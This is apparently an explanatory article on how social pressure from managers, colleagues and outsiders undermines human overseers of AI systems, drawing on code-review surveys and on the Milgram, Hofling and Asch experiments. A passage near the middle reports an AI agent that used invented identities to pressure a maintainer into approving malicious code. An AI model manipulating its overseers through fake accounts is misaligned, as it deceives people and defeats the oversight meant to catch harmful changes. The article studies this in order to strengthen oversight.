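# Third-party social pressure on the human overseers of AI systems

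## What an overseer does and who can put pressure on them

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person monitors an AI system and can refuse, correct or stop what it does. The overseer is whoever holds that power over a given action, such as a radiologist who checks a machine's reading of a scan or a programmer who reviews code that an AI agent has written. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight depends on the overseer's willingness to refuse, but other people often have an interest in approval. When they make it socially difficult to refuse, they put the overseer under social pressure. If the pressure works, the overseer may give a harmful approval, meaning consent to an action that their own criteria should have led them to refuse.

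In software development, a programmer might ask Copilot, the AI coding agent of the code-hosting company GitHub, to fix a fault in a login page. The agent writes the fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that enters the product only when someone merges it. If the project requires approvals, the programmer's own does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so another reviewer has to approve the change. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this is meant to ensure an independent review before the merge. Suppose the second reviewer finds that the change also loosens the rule on who may read customer records, with no explanation. Normally she would send it back. But the release goes out at five, the programmer has written twice to ask what is holding things up, and two teammates have already left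 approving comments, though none of the three has mentioned the customer records.

She does have standards to apply. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a change. Respondents wanted a change of limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answered questions, and someone who would own the code afterwards. The loosened rule fails on scope and rationale. The hurry is not unusual either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company, and 41% of those who answered the question felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Interviewees traced the pressure to the code's authors, team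 culture and leaders, and one said, "They want an approval, they don't want a review."

This process no longer always requires a human reviewer. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an approval from Copilot's own review tool count toward the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default.

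### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met to a degree that suits the case. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer might have a stop button on a factory robot, or the right to disregard the recommendation of a tool that assesses university applications. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk coming and to know what would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through, which someone who is sleep-deprived or very bored may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce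 the risk, with due regard for the interests of users and others. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

Social pressure has almost no effect on causal power. The reviewer is as able to reject the change after the third impatient message as before the first. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing, from options that are real but unattractive. Social pressure works by making a real option unattractive. But if a manager reverses every refusal by the next morning, refusing has become a pseudo-option.

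Social pressure mainly harms an overseer's intentions. A reviewer may want both to reduce risk and to stay liked by her team. These aims are usually compatible, and pressure matters when they conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe something similar in their discussion of accountability. An overseer who must file a report after overriding the system may let a bad output stand if she doubts that her explanation will sound good enough. Their list of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, which they say is incomplete, does not include social pressure itself, though accountability, role conflict and time pressure can each involve some of it.

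It is harder to say whether social pressure removes an overseer's self-control. Someone who resolves to refuse and then approves because the manager is standing at her desk has failed to follow through, but she could have refused. Since the definitions tie self-control to moral responsibility, if every uncomfortable conversation destroyed self-control, nobody who gave way to a colleague would be morally responsible for the approval. It seems better to keep the loss of self-control for extreme cases and to treat everyday pressure as a threat to intentions. Tiredness probably moves the boundary between the two. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that weaken self-control. *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings*, a study of people's behaviour at work, reports the effect described in its title.

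Pressure also reduces an overseer's epistemic access, because a hurried reviewer reads less, and one who hears several colleagues call the change safe may stop checking it.

### Who can reach the overseer

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram of what flows to and from the people who oversee an AI system. Three outside parties communicate with them. Users, meaning anyone who interacts with the system, send feedback and reports. Superiors, such as the organisation's management, send instructions and receive reports. An external advisory board, similar to an ethics board, sends guidelines on the aims of oversight and which actions are appropriate.

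Ditz and colleagues also rank these parties by their formal rights. Superiors stand above the overseers, users stand below them, and the advisory board has no rights inside the system. But formal rank is a poor guide to how much an overseer risks socially by refusing someone. The programmer in the login example counts as a user and has less say over the change than the reviewer, but she will need a favour from him next week. A customer cannot order an overseer to do anything but can complain to someone who can. The advisory board seems the least likely to apply pressure in any single case because it deals in general guidelines, but an overseer will remember a guideline in favour of speed when a hurried request arrives.

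Ditz and colleagues' diagram shows the overseers as one unit, with no separate box for workmates, though they note that a team may share the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this sharing more. It describes oversight as often spread over individuals, levels of a hierarchy and even separate organisations. In one hospital, for example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. Dividing the work this way can improve the checking, and it also adds people whose opinion the overseer has reason to care about. The diagram therefore needs to include workmates and fellow overseers, as well as outsiders with no role in the organisation, such as a stranger who comments on a public code project. In what follows, a third party is anyone other than the overseer and the AI system.

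### Social pressure and its neighbours

Social pressure is influence that works through the social consequences of refusing, not through reasons that bear on the decision. Those consequences may be a colleague's irritation, a reputation for being difficult, or the awkwardness of being the only one to object. They can become milder as well as more severe. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% agreed that code authors now take comments on their code less personally than they did before AI-assisted programming, and 12% disagreed. One interviewee thought this was because both sides can now blame the machine.

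Social pressure is easy to confuse with other causes of bad approvals. A forged test result misleads the reviewer about the change itself, so she would approve it even with no one around to pressure her. An AI system that argues for its own proposal persuades her directly, without a third party. Bribery works even on people who don't care what others think, because it pays them. A threat attaches a penalty to refusal, such as dismissal or the exposure of a secret. Ditz and colleagues class it as a loss of self-control, because another person is then steering the overseer's actions. Threats and social pressure differ by degree, and a remark that everyone will remember who held up the release falls roughly on the border between them.

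Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, can arise without any involvement from other people. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It becomes more likely as the machine gets better. After the machine has made sound changes for months, it is rational for an overseer to turn to other work, and if nothing goes wrong for a while, the inattention can become a habit.

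Automation bias and social pressure look alike from outside because both leave behind an approval with a person's name on it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They argue that people and AI systems adapt to each other under organisational pressure until review turns into confirmation. The two causes probably reinforce each other, since it is easier to hurry a reviewer past the two-hundredth change when the previous 199 were fine. But they need different remedies. Sterz and colleagues mention the idea of withholding the machine's answer until the overseer has formed a view, which may reduce automation bias but does nothing about pressure from a manager.

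### Wanting acceptance and trusting others' judgement

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two ways that other people influence a judgement, and their terms are now standard. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", where a person goes along to win acceptance or avoid disapproval. Under informational influence, a person takes what others say as evidence about reality. The reviewer who approves to avoid annoying her team is under normative influence, which is social pressure in the sense above. If she approves because two competent teammates have looked and seen no problem, the influence is informational.

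An employee may obey a manager because she worries about her standing or because the manager probably knows more. Obedience here means doing what a person with apparent authority directs. The same two reasons can lead to conformity, which means bringing one's answer or conduct into line with a group's.

Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two influences commonly occur together, so an overseer may not know which one affected a decision. They also pointed out that people can say things they don't believe in order to agree with others. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* calls this public agreement without a change of mind "compliance", as opposed to "acceptance". A reviewer who merely complied still knows about the customer records and might say so if someone asked her in private. One who has accepted her teammates' view no longer sees a problem,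 so asking her in private will not reveal it.

Which kind of influence dominates should depend on who is speaking. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* ties normative influence to lasting relationships, such as those with family, friends or colleagues, and suggests that strangers may rely more on cues about how others behave. On that reasoning, a manager or teammate would press an overseer mainly through approval and blame, while an unknown account on the internet would be most effective when it appears to offer a second opinion.

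Taking a second opinion seriously is often sound. *Collective Behaviours* states that when everyone but one person holds an opinion, it is legitimate to infer that the majority is correct, so long as nobody has a plausible reason to suspect them of lying. For an overseer, it matters at least as much whether the others formed their views separately. Two teammates' approvals of a change are two pieces of evidence if both teammates read it, but only one if the second approved because the first had.

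### A test and five hard cases

Reasons and pressure usually arrive in the same message. To separate them, an overseer can ask whether the decision would change if the same information came from someone with no power to reward or blame them. Deutsch and Gerard's theory gives this test some support. They predicted that normative influence would weaken when a person believed that nobody could identify their judgement, and imagining a powerless speaker also removes the fear of blame. In the login example, the reviewer imagines that a stranger sent the messages. The release is still at five and delay may still do some harm, but nothing in the messages is about the customer records. She would refuse the stranger, so if she approves the real request, the pressure is the reason.

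Now suppose a colleague points out that a separate part of the system checks every request for customer records, so the loosened rule exposes nothing. The reviewer can legitimately approve the change for that reason, which would be just as good coming from a stranger who could show the code. But a colleague may also offer experience. An assurance that a file is never used is worth more from someone who has run the system for six years. The speaker imagined in the test must therefore have the colleague's knowledge and track record, and lack only the power to make things unpleasant for the reviewer.

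The decision is harder when refusal would really harm the user. If someone is locked out of an account with rent due tonight, the overseer should consider that loss, and an overseer who treated every plea as manipulation would be a bad one. But the loss should not count for more because this user is angry or threatening to complain while the customers whose records the change would expose are silent. The test detects fear of a complaint but not sympathy, which can distort a judgement even when the person pleading has no power. A written note of the losses on both sides would probably help the overseer more in such a case.

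The test used alone gives the wrong answer when the instruction comes from a superior who has the right to decide. The decision would change if the instruction came from a powerless stranger, and it should, because an organisation can give a manager the final word on which risks to accept. The important question is whose decision it then becomes. If a manager sends the release out and records the decision under his own name, he has become the overseer for that action, and the reviewer has only lost a disagreement. If he wants the reviewer's name on the approval, he is asking her to certify a judgement she does not hold, and the record will show an independent check that never took place. General instructions about the work, such as which changes need review, are ordinary management unless they leave no time to review anything.

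Pressure can also push an overseer toward refusal. Users might demand that a project reject a sound repair because an AI system wrote it, and a reviewer who gives in to their anger has yielded to social pressure just as much as one who approves a change to please a manager. Harmful approvals are usually the greater worry because they may be impossible to undo, whereas a refusal tends to leave things as they were and can be reversed later. There are exceptions, such as refusing to repair a security hole, which leaves the hole open. A crowd's complaints can also contain evidence. If three hundred users separately report that a change locks them out, the number of reports is evidence of a problem, whatever their tone.

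Finally, the supposed colleague may not exist. An apparent third party is an account or voice that seems to be an independent person but is run by the AI system or an attacker. The reviewer does not know this and still feels she has something to lose by refusing, so the influence counts as social pressure. If the AI system made the same plea under its own name, it would be direct persuasion, and she could discount it. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a real case in which an agent under test used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student who had raised the alarm began to doubt his conclusion after replies from two of the agent's accounts, until he ran the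 code himself. Neither account had any evident power to reward or blame him. If he took the second account's reply as an independent opinion, the influence was informational and the test would have missed it. To guard against false agreement, an overseer has to ask how many separate people have actually examined the change.

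## Obedience: pressure from people with authority

Unlike the invented accounts in the AISI incident, which had no authority over the people they wrote to, an overseer's manager has authority over the overseer. Most research on how authority affects someone who would rather refuse goes back to experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. The participants had a good reason to stop and were free to do so, but the person in charge wanted them to go on. An overseer is in much the same position when a superior wants an approval, although Milgram's participants were not checking a machine.

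### Milgram's procedure

Milgram recruited members of the public, mainly men, for what he called a study of learning. Each participant became the "teacher", and a second man, who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram, became the "learner". The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, going up one switch each time. The shock generator had 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts, labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" (Milgram, 1963). The generator was a dummy, and the learner's reactions followed a script.

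Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, quote the script from the best-known version, in which the learner has a heart complaint. At 150 volts the learner says that his heart is starting to bother him and demands to be let out. By 330 volts he is screaming. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in order. He first said "Please continue", then that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that it was absolutely essential to continue, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

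Psychiatrists who read the plan expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts. In this version, 26 of 40 did.

Most participants in Milgram's experiment who kept giving shocks after the learner first demanded to be let out, at 150 volts, continued to the end. *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception* (Künstler, 2024) reports a count by the psychologist Jerry Burger. Of the 14 people who refused to finish, one stopped before 150 volts and six stopped immediately after. Of the 33 who went past that point, 79% finished. An overseer who approves one questionable step may find it just as hard to object to the next, though the participants who continued may have been more compliant from the start.

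### How the results varied

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and textbooks usually discuss only a few of them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results, checked against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. (This is Nick Haslam, not the Alexander Haslam of *Shock Treatment*.) It leaves out two versions in which obeying the experimenter meant stopping. Across the other 21 versions, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) reached 450 volts. Most participants therefore did not finish, although in some versions nobody told them to.

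| What was different | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Baseline: learner audible from the next room, experimenter present | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and a fellow teacher takes charge | 11 of 20 |
| Shabby office in the town of Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 |
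| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter absent, having left a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |
| Three teachers each propose a level and the lowest counts | 7 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
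| Participant chooses the level, with no directions | 1 of 40 |

The versions with fellow teachers, all of whom worked for Milgram, are directly relevant to overseers who work in teams. Four more people finished than in the baseline when two fellow teachers urged the participant on, and 21 fewer finished when two refused to continue. The experimenter was already pressing everyone to continue, so more encouragement may have added little. A refusal gave participants new information, because they saw somebody say no to the experimenter and come to no harm. In a plain-language summary of the analysis, Haslam (2014), in *Research Ethics*, points out that Milgram's participants were isolated, and advises anyone under pressure to obey to find allies.

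The version with three proposals is less famous and perhaps more useful. The lowest proposal counted, and the experimenter gave no direction to go up, so a participant could hold the level down by naming a low number, without arguing with anyone. Only 7 of 40 participants ended up at 450 volts, even though the other two teachers always proposed a higher shock. A software project that lets a single reviewer block a change gives that reviewer a similar power, as long as blocking it causes no more fuss than naming a number.

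Authority could also make participants stop. In one of the two versions that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry left out, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner asked to carry on, and all 20 participants stopped. When two experimenters gave opposite instructions, only 4 of 20 went to the end. A superior who backs a refusal therefore seems to have at least as much influence as one who wants an approval.

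### Separating the causes

Many of these versions differ from the baseline in more than one way. When a fellow teacher took charge, for example, the experimenter had also left the room. To separate such effects, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry coded every version on 14 properties and fitted a logistic regression, a model of how each property changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The odds are the number who finished divided by the number who did not. In the baseline they were 25 to 15, or about 1.7, and with two refusing peers they were 4 to 36, or about 0.11. If *p* is the probability of reaching 450 volts, the model has the form

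ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if a version has the property and 0 if it does not, except that closeness to the learner runs from 0 to 3. A property with coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by e to the power *b*. Giving no directions (coefficient −2.79) cut the odds to about a sixteenth, refusing peers (−2.49) to about a twelfth, and an absent experimenter (−1.14) to about a third. Having someone else press the switch (2.22) multiplied the odds by about nine. Peers who urged obedience roughly doubled the odds, but that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

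Obedience also fell when the experimenters disagreed, when the learner was nearer, and when the learner was a friend or relative. The prestige of the setting made no detectable difference, nor did the participant's sex or the learner's heart complaint once the model had adjusted for the other factors. Factors on the experimenter's side and the learner's side predicted obedience about equally well, so an account of pressure on overseers that considers only the boss would leave out equally strong predictors.

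The eighth result was strange because obedience was higher when the person in charge was a fellow participant with no scientific standing. The experimenter was away in both versions where this happened, so the fair comparison is with the other versions without him. In those, 24 of 80 people finished, compared with 11 of 20 when a fellow participant was in charge. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry say the finding may be unreliable, but they conclude that earlier writers probably overrated the importance of legitimate authority. A colleague who just starts giving instructions may get more compliance than their rank would suggest.

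Small differences between Milgram's versions may not be meaningful. He designed the versions one at a time, to follow up whatever interested him, and used only 20 or 40 people in each. If 4 people out of 20 obey, a standard calculation puts the true rate between about 6% and 44%. Two of the versions differed only in which actors played the experimenter and the learner, yet 26 people obeyed to the end in one and 20 in the other. A gap of six people can therefore come from casting or chance. Four more people obeyed when peers urged them on, which is within that range, but 21 fewer obeyed when peers refused, which is far outside it.

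Statistics cannot fix some of the other problems. Peers refused in only one version, and someone else pressed the switch in only one, so any unrecorded oddity in those sessions would look like an effect of the peers' refusal or of not pressing the switch. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four prods. Some participants doubted that the shocks were real, and if some versions were harder to believe than others, as Milgram's notes suggest, that may explain some of the differences in their results.

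### Why people went on

Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's participants kept going. The answer matters for oversight because each explanation implies a different weakness in the overseer.

Milgram explained obedience by an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels fully responsible for the result. This would explain why 37 of 40 participants went along when another person pressed the switch. If he was right, an overseer might stop applying her own criteria when a manager says "I'll take responsibility for this one". The remedy would be to make it clear to her that the decision is hers.

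The evidence for such a state is mixed. Milgram later asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible, as the theory suggests, but those who had obeyed blamed the experimenter only slightly more than they blamed themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), who defend Milgram's account in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, reply that participants answered afterwards, when they had time for self-reproach, and may have felt differently at the generator. That is possible, but it leaves the theory without a direct measurement to support it. According to the reference article *Obedience to Authority*, some researchers now doubt that the state exists.

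The prods used in Milgram's experiments are a bigger problem for the view that participants were obeying orders. Only the fourth prod is plainly an order, and people who heard it nearly always refused to continue. Haslam, Reicher and Millard concede that anyone who heard the fourth prod had already resisted three times, but they cite a later experiment in which different people heard different prods, and the order was still the least effective. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command. They add that the fourth prod broke a promise, because the experimenter had told participants they could leave whenever they liked.

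Haslam, Reicher and Millard prefer an explanation called engaged followership. People continue because they identify with the experimenter and his scientific purpose, and they stop when they identify more with the learner. On this account, orders fail because they treat the participant as a subordinate instead of a partner. To test this, the researchers had 14 professional actors develop characters with a film director. The actors then took part, in character and without knowing what was coming, in a restaging of five versions of Milgram's experiment. All 14 went past 150 volts, and nearly all who heard the fourth prod refused. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. But 14 actors are a small sample for supporting a theory, and the researchers measured identification in interviews afterwards, when those who had given strong shocks would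 have had a motive to speak well of the experiment's purpose.

If followership is the right explanation, committed overseers are the most at risk. An overseer who believes in her hospital's new diagnostic system might let a doubtful result through when a manager who shares her belief asks her to, so that the trial can finish on time. A blunt order might make her reconsider, but some loyalty to the patients or to her profession would help her more. Grzyb and Dolinski raise a serious objection, however. Experts who rated Milgram's heart-complaint version thought that participants would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet obedience in that version was among the highest he recorded. Another study by Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues found just as much obedience when the supposed research was a commercial marketing test.

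A third explanation is that people cannot face the confrontation. Milgram noticed that his participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski report a comparison that Künstler made in another paper. Average completion was 11.25% in versions where participants could stop without a confrontation and 54.61% in versions where they could not. The fall from 25 to 9 when the experimenter left the room fits this explanation well, since the scientific purpose was the same and only the experimenter was missing. But the comparison uses versions that Milgram had already run, and those without a confrontation differed in other ways too. When participants chose the shock level themselves, for instance, they had nobody to defy but also no instruction to follow.

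Of the three explanations, this one is closest to social pressure as the previous section defined it. It predicts compliance without acceptance, in which the overseer knows the approval is wrong and would probably refuse the same request if she could refuse through a form. An overseer who has taken on her manager's goals would approve either way. She would even pass the powerless-stranger test, because she fears nobody and thinks she is acting for good reasons.

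Künstler emphasizes rules. Before the first shock, the participant accepted a procedure under which every wrong answer earned a shock 15 volts higher than the last. On his account, the learner's mistakes then created the obligation to continue, without anyone having to give an order. The experimenter had power because no one else could release the participant from the agreement, and each prod was in effect a refusal to do so. Künstler describes this as a research programme that still needs detail, but it fits a familiar kind of approval. A reviewer who has agreed to pass any change that clears the automatic tests may feel that she would be breaking her word if she rejected a dangerous change that cleared them.

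None of these accounts explains all the results, and people in the same position may well have had different reasons. Fear of confrontation is a useful explanation because it suggests an easy remedy, which is to give overseers a way to refuse without causing a scene. This would do little harm even if another explanation is correct.

### Newer experiments

Ethics committees no longer allow the original procedure, so researchers have shortened it. Grzyb and Dolinski ran an experiment in Poland with 80 people and stopped it at the tenth switch, 150 volts. They had noticed that Milgram's "teacher" tested the learner but never taught him anything. Half of their participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, while the other half only tested him. An actor playing a professor gave the instructions.

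Of the 40 participants who only examined the learner, 36 pressed all ten switches (90%), compared with 31 of the 40 who had also taught the learner (77.5%). The difference was in the direction the researchers expected, but it was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly more obedience among those who had taught to far less. The experimenter had to use more prods on those who had taught (a median of 0.5 against 0), and this difference was statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski take it as a sign of resistance that would have led to refusals in a longer experiment, which is reasonable but unproven. They acknowledge that time spent together might explain the result just as well as responsibility does, though in earlier studies merely chatting with the learner had no effect.

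To reduce stress, Grzyb and Dolinski removed the learner's demand, at 150 volts, to be let out. The 90% obedience rate in their study therefore does not mean that people have become more obedient since the 1960s, because that demand had stopped many of Milgram's refusers.

In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, whose profession depends on obedience, and compared them with 56 civilians from an earlier study. In each of two runs, a participant heard 80 instructions to send a shock to another person's hand and 40 instructions not to, and chose which button to press each time. The shocks were real, but the researchers had secretly lowered them to a level that made the hand twitch without hurting. Each shock earned five cents, which went to charity in the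 cadets' case.

The cadets disobeyed slightly less than the civilians. In the two runs, 62% and 66% of the cadets refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock, compared with 75% and 71% of the civilians. Every cadet refused at least once, and six refused more than nine times out of ten. Five civilians, but no cadets, gave many shocks that nobody had ordered. Cadets choose to join the army and have to be accepted, so the gap may come from selection as much as from training.

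The wording of the instructions in Tricoche and colleagues' study may matter more to oversight than the comparison. In pilot sessions nobody disobeyed, because participants thought refusing would spoil the research. The researchers then added a short statement telling participants that they did not have to follow the instructions and that the decision was theirs, and most people refused some of the time. Grzyb and Dolinski's participants were told at least three times that they could withdraw and keep their money, yet the great majority went on to the last switch. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, including in how much pain participants thought they were causing. Still, walking out of an experiment is a much bigger step than pressing the other button. An overseer may find it easier to refuse if she has a reject button beside the approve button and a manager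 has said she may use it than if she has only a general right to raise concerns.

### The case against the familiar story

Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that the popular moral of Milgram's work, that almost anyone will do terrible things under orders, was largely constructed. Drawing on archival work by others, he says that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance and timed the first sessions to coincide with the climax of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. The teaching film played down the people who resisted. In interviews after the sessions, the questioners pressed participants until they explained their behaviour in terms of obedience. More broadly, Lönnqvist claims that journals, textbooks and the media reward gloomy findings about human nature, and that institutions which supervise and train people find them useful.

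Lönnqvist makes a similar complaint about Asch's conformity experiments. He accepts that Milgram demonstrated the influence of situations, but he objects to treating the result as a settled conclusion about human nature. His critique applies most strongly to the 65% figure, which came from a procedure tuned to produce a high number. It is less of a problem for the comparison between the version that 25 participants completed and the one that only 4 completed when two peers refused, because Milgram had no obvious reason to tune the second version toward disobedience. A report on oversight that cited the 65% as the share of overseers who would give in to a manager would make the mistake Lönnqvist describes. His argument can also be applied to oversight, since a gloomy view of reviewers helps to sell training courses and monitoring software.

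### Nurses and the voice on the telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published a test of obedience among professionals at their own workplace, whereas Milgram's participants were amateurs in an unfamiliar situation. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a caller calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The label gave 10 milligrams as the daily maximum, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, and hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephone order.

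Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug before a hidden observer stopped them. The drug was an inert pill and Dr Smith was one of the researchers, so the experiment was also an early test of impersonation. Only one nurse questioned who he was. In another hospital, the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. The two figures do not measure how far anyone misjudged herself, because the second group were different people, mostly students, with nothing at stake. They are still a good reason not to rely on a reviewer's assurance that she would resist pressure.

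In interviews afterwards, about half of those who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Failing to check a dose and trusting an expert both differ somewhat from giving in to pressure. But the nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. When everyone routinely breaks the rule against telephone orders, nurses stop treating such an order as a warning sign, and a nurse who suddenly enforces the rule looks difficult.

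In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a test with 18 nurses and got nearly the opposite result. Only 2 were prepared to give an overdose. The caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, a familiar sedative, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. All three conditions changed together, so nobody can say which one made the difference. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to talk to others. Knowing the drug seems at least as likely, since a nurse who has often given Valium can see for herself that the dose is wrong. The physician's name is the least likely cause, because a known doctor should be easier to obey than a stranger, unless he is also easier to question. Professional habits may also have changed in the eleven years between the two publications.

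Later research suggests that having colleagues nearby is not enough to prevent obedience. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 teams practised resuscitating a child and a senior physician, who was in on the experiment, ordered the wrong heart drug. Half of the teams followed the order, even though each had several professionals in the room. Teams complied more often when the physician behaved more hierarchically and when members were poor at challenging one another. In a 2022 simulation by Violato and colleagues, 38 of 59 paramedic and respiratory care students challenged a senior anaesthesiologist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. The rate of deference in both studies was well below Hofling's 95%, but deference was not rare. JoVE reports a 1995 finding that nurses who refused had a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those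 who complied. This fits Milgram's theory, as well as Grzyb and Dolinski's finding that people who had taught needed extra prods.

### From the laboratory to a trained overseer

The percentages do not carry over to AI oversight. Milgram's participants had never met the task before, had no criteria of their own for when to stop and had good reason to think that the experimenter understood his machine better than they did. A competent overseer has criteria, and she may know the system better than the manager who is hurrying her. Refusing is also part of her job, while Milgram's participants had to step out of their role to refuse. Training and written rules do not guarantee that she will resist pressure, though. Hofling's nurses had both, and the maximum dose was printed on the box, but they had no experience with the drug. By analogy, a radiologist should be harder to pressure into accepting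 a false reading of a common fracture than into accepting a new system's score for a disease she rarely sees.

The effect of seeing someone else refuse probably carries over to overseers, because it was very large and an overseer's colleagues are real people whose judgement she respects. A team could use this by letting every reviewer see that others have rejected changes and kept their jobs. Distance from the people at risk is likely to matter too. In Milgram's laboratory, 26 of 40 participants obeyed to the end when they could not hear the learner through the wall and 25 of 40 did when they could, but only 16 did when the learner was in the same room. An overseer who approves a change to customer records never has the customers in the room, and is if anything further from them than any of Milgram's participants were from the learner.

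The version in which another person pressed the switch is harder to apply to overseers. Like the participants in that version, an overseer doesn't carry out the action herself, because the AI system does so after she approves it. But she may be the last person able to prevent it, whereas a participant who only read out words could easily think the man at the switch was responsible. An overseer who is one of five required approvers, each assuming that the others have checked, seems closer to the 37 of 40 participants who obeyed.

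Physical distance from a superior does not reliably protect against pressure to obey. It lowered obedience in Milgram's laboratory, but Hofling's nurses complied with a stranger on the telephone. They had dealt with such calls many times, and they would have to keep working with doctors who disliked being refused. An overseer's manager, unlike Milgram's experimenter, still has power over her after the encounter, including through her next performance review.

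## Conformity: pressure from colleagues and groups

An overseer's colleagues can put pressure on her by all disagreeing with her, even though they usually cannot give her orders or write her performance review. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that unanimous disagreement is often enough to change what a person says. He had students answer a question aloud after the rest of their group had given the wrong answer. The question was so easy that people working alone almost never missed it.

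### Asch's lines

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure, in which seven to nine male students sat in two rows in a classroom. The experimenter put up two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three numbered lines. Each student in turn called out the number of the line that matched the single one. All but one were confederates, who worked for Asch and followed a script. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke.

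In six of the 18 rounds, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which made them seem trustworthy. In the other 12, they all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. When the participant disagreed, nobody argued with him, and Asch had told the confederates not to stare at him or act surprised.

When 37 students judged the same lines on their own, they got 0.7% of the answers wrong. The 123 participants who faced a group got 36.8% wrong. Of these participants, 29 (24%) never followed the group, and 27% followed it in at least eight of the 12 rounds. Most answers were correct, and Asch concluded that the lines themselves had more influence than the group did.

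People also tended to keep responding as they had at the start. Asch ran a longer version in which 19 participants faced 36 wrong answers. The error rate was 37.6%, and nobody who held out for the first eight rounds gave in later. An overseer's first disagreement with a new team may therefore matter a good deal, unless the people who held out early were already more independent.

In interviews reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), participants gave different reasons for going along with the group. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, and some did not want to spoil the results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. All of those who yielded underestimated how often they had done it. Some of those who held out came to believe that the group was right but kept reporting what they saw because they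 thought that was their job, which is a reasonable example for an overseer to follow.

### Group size, allies and written answers

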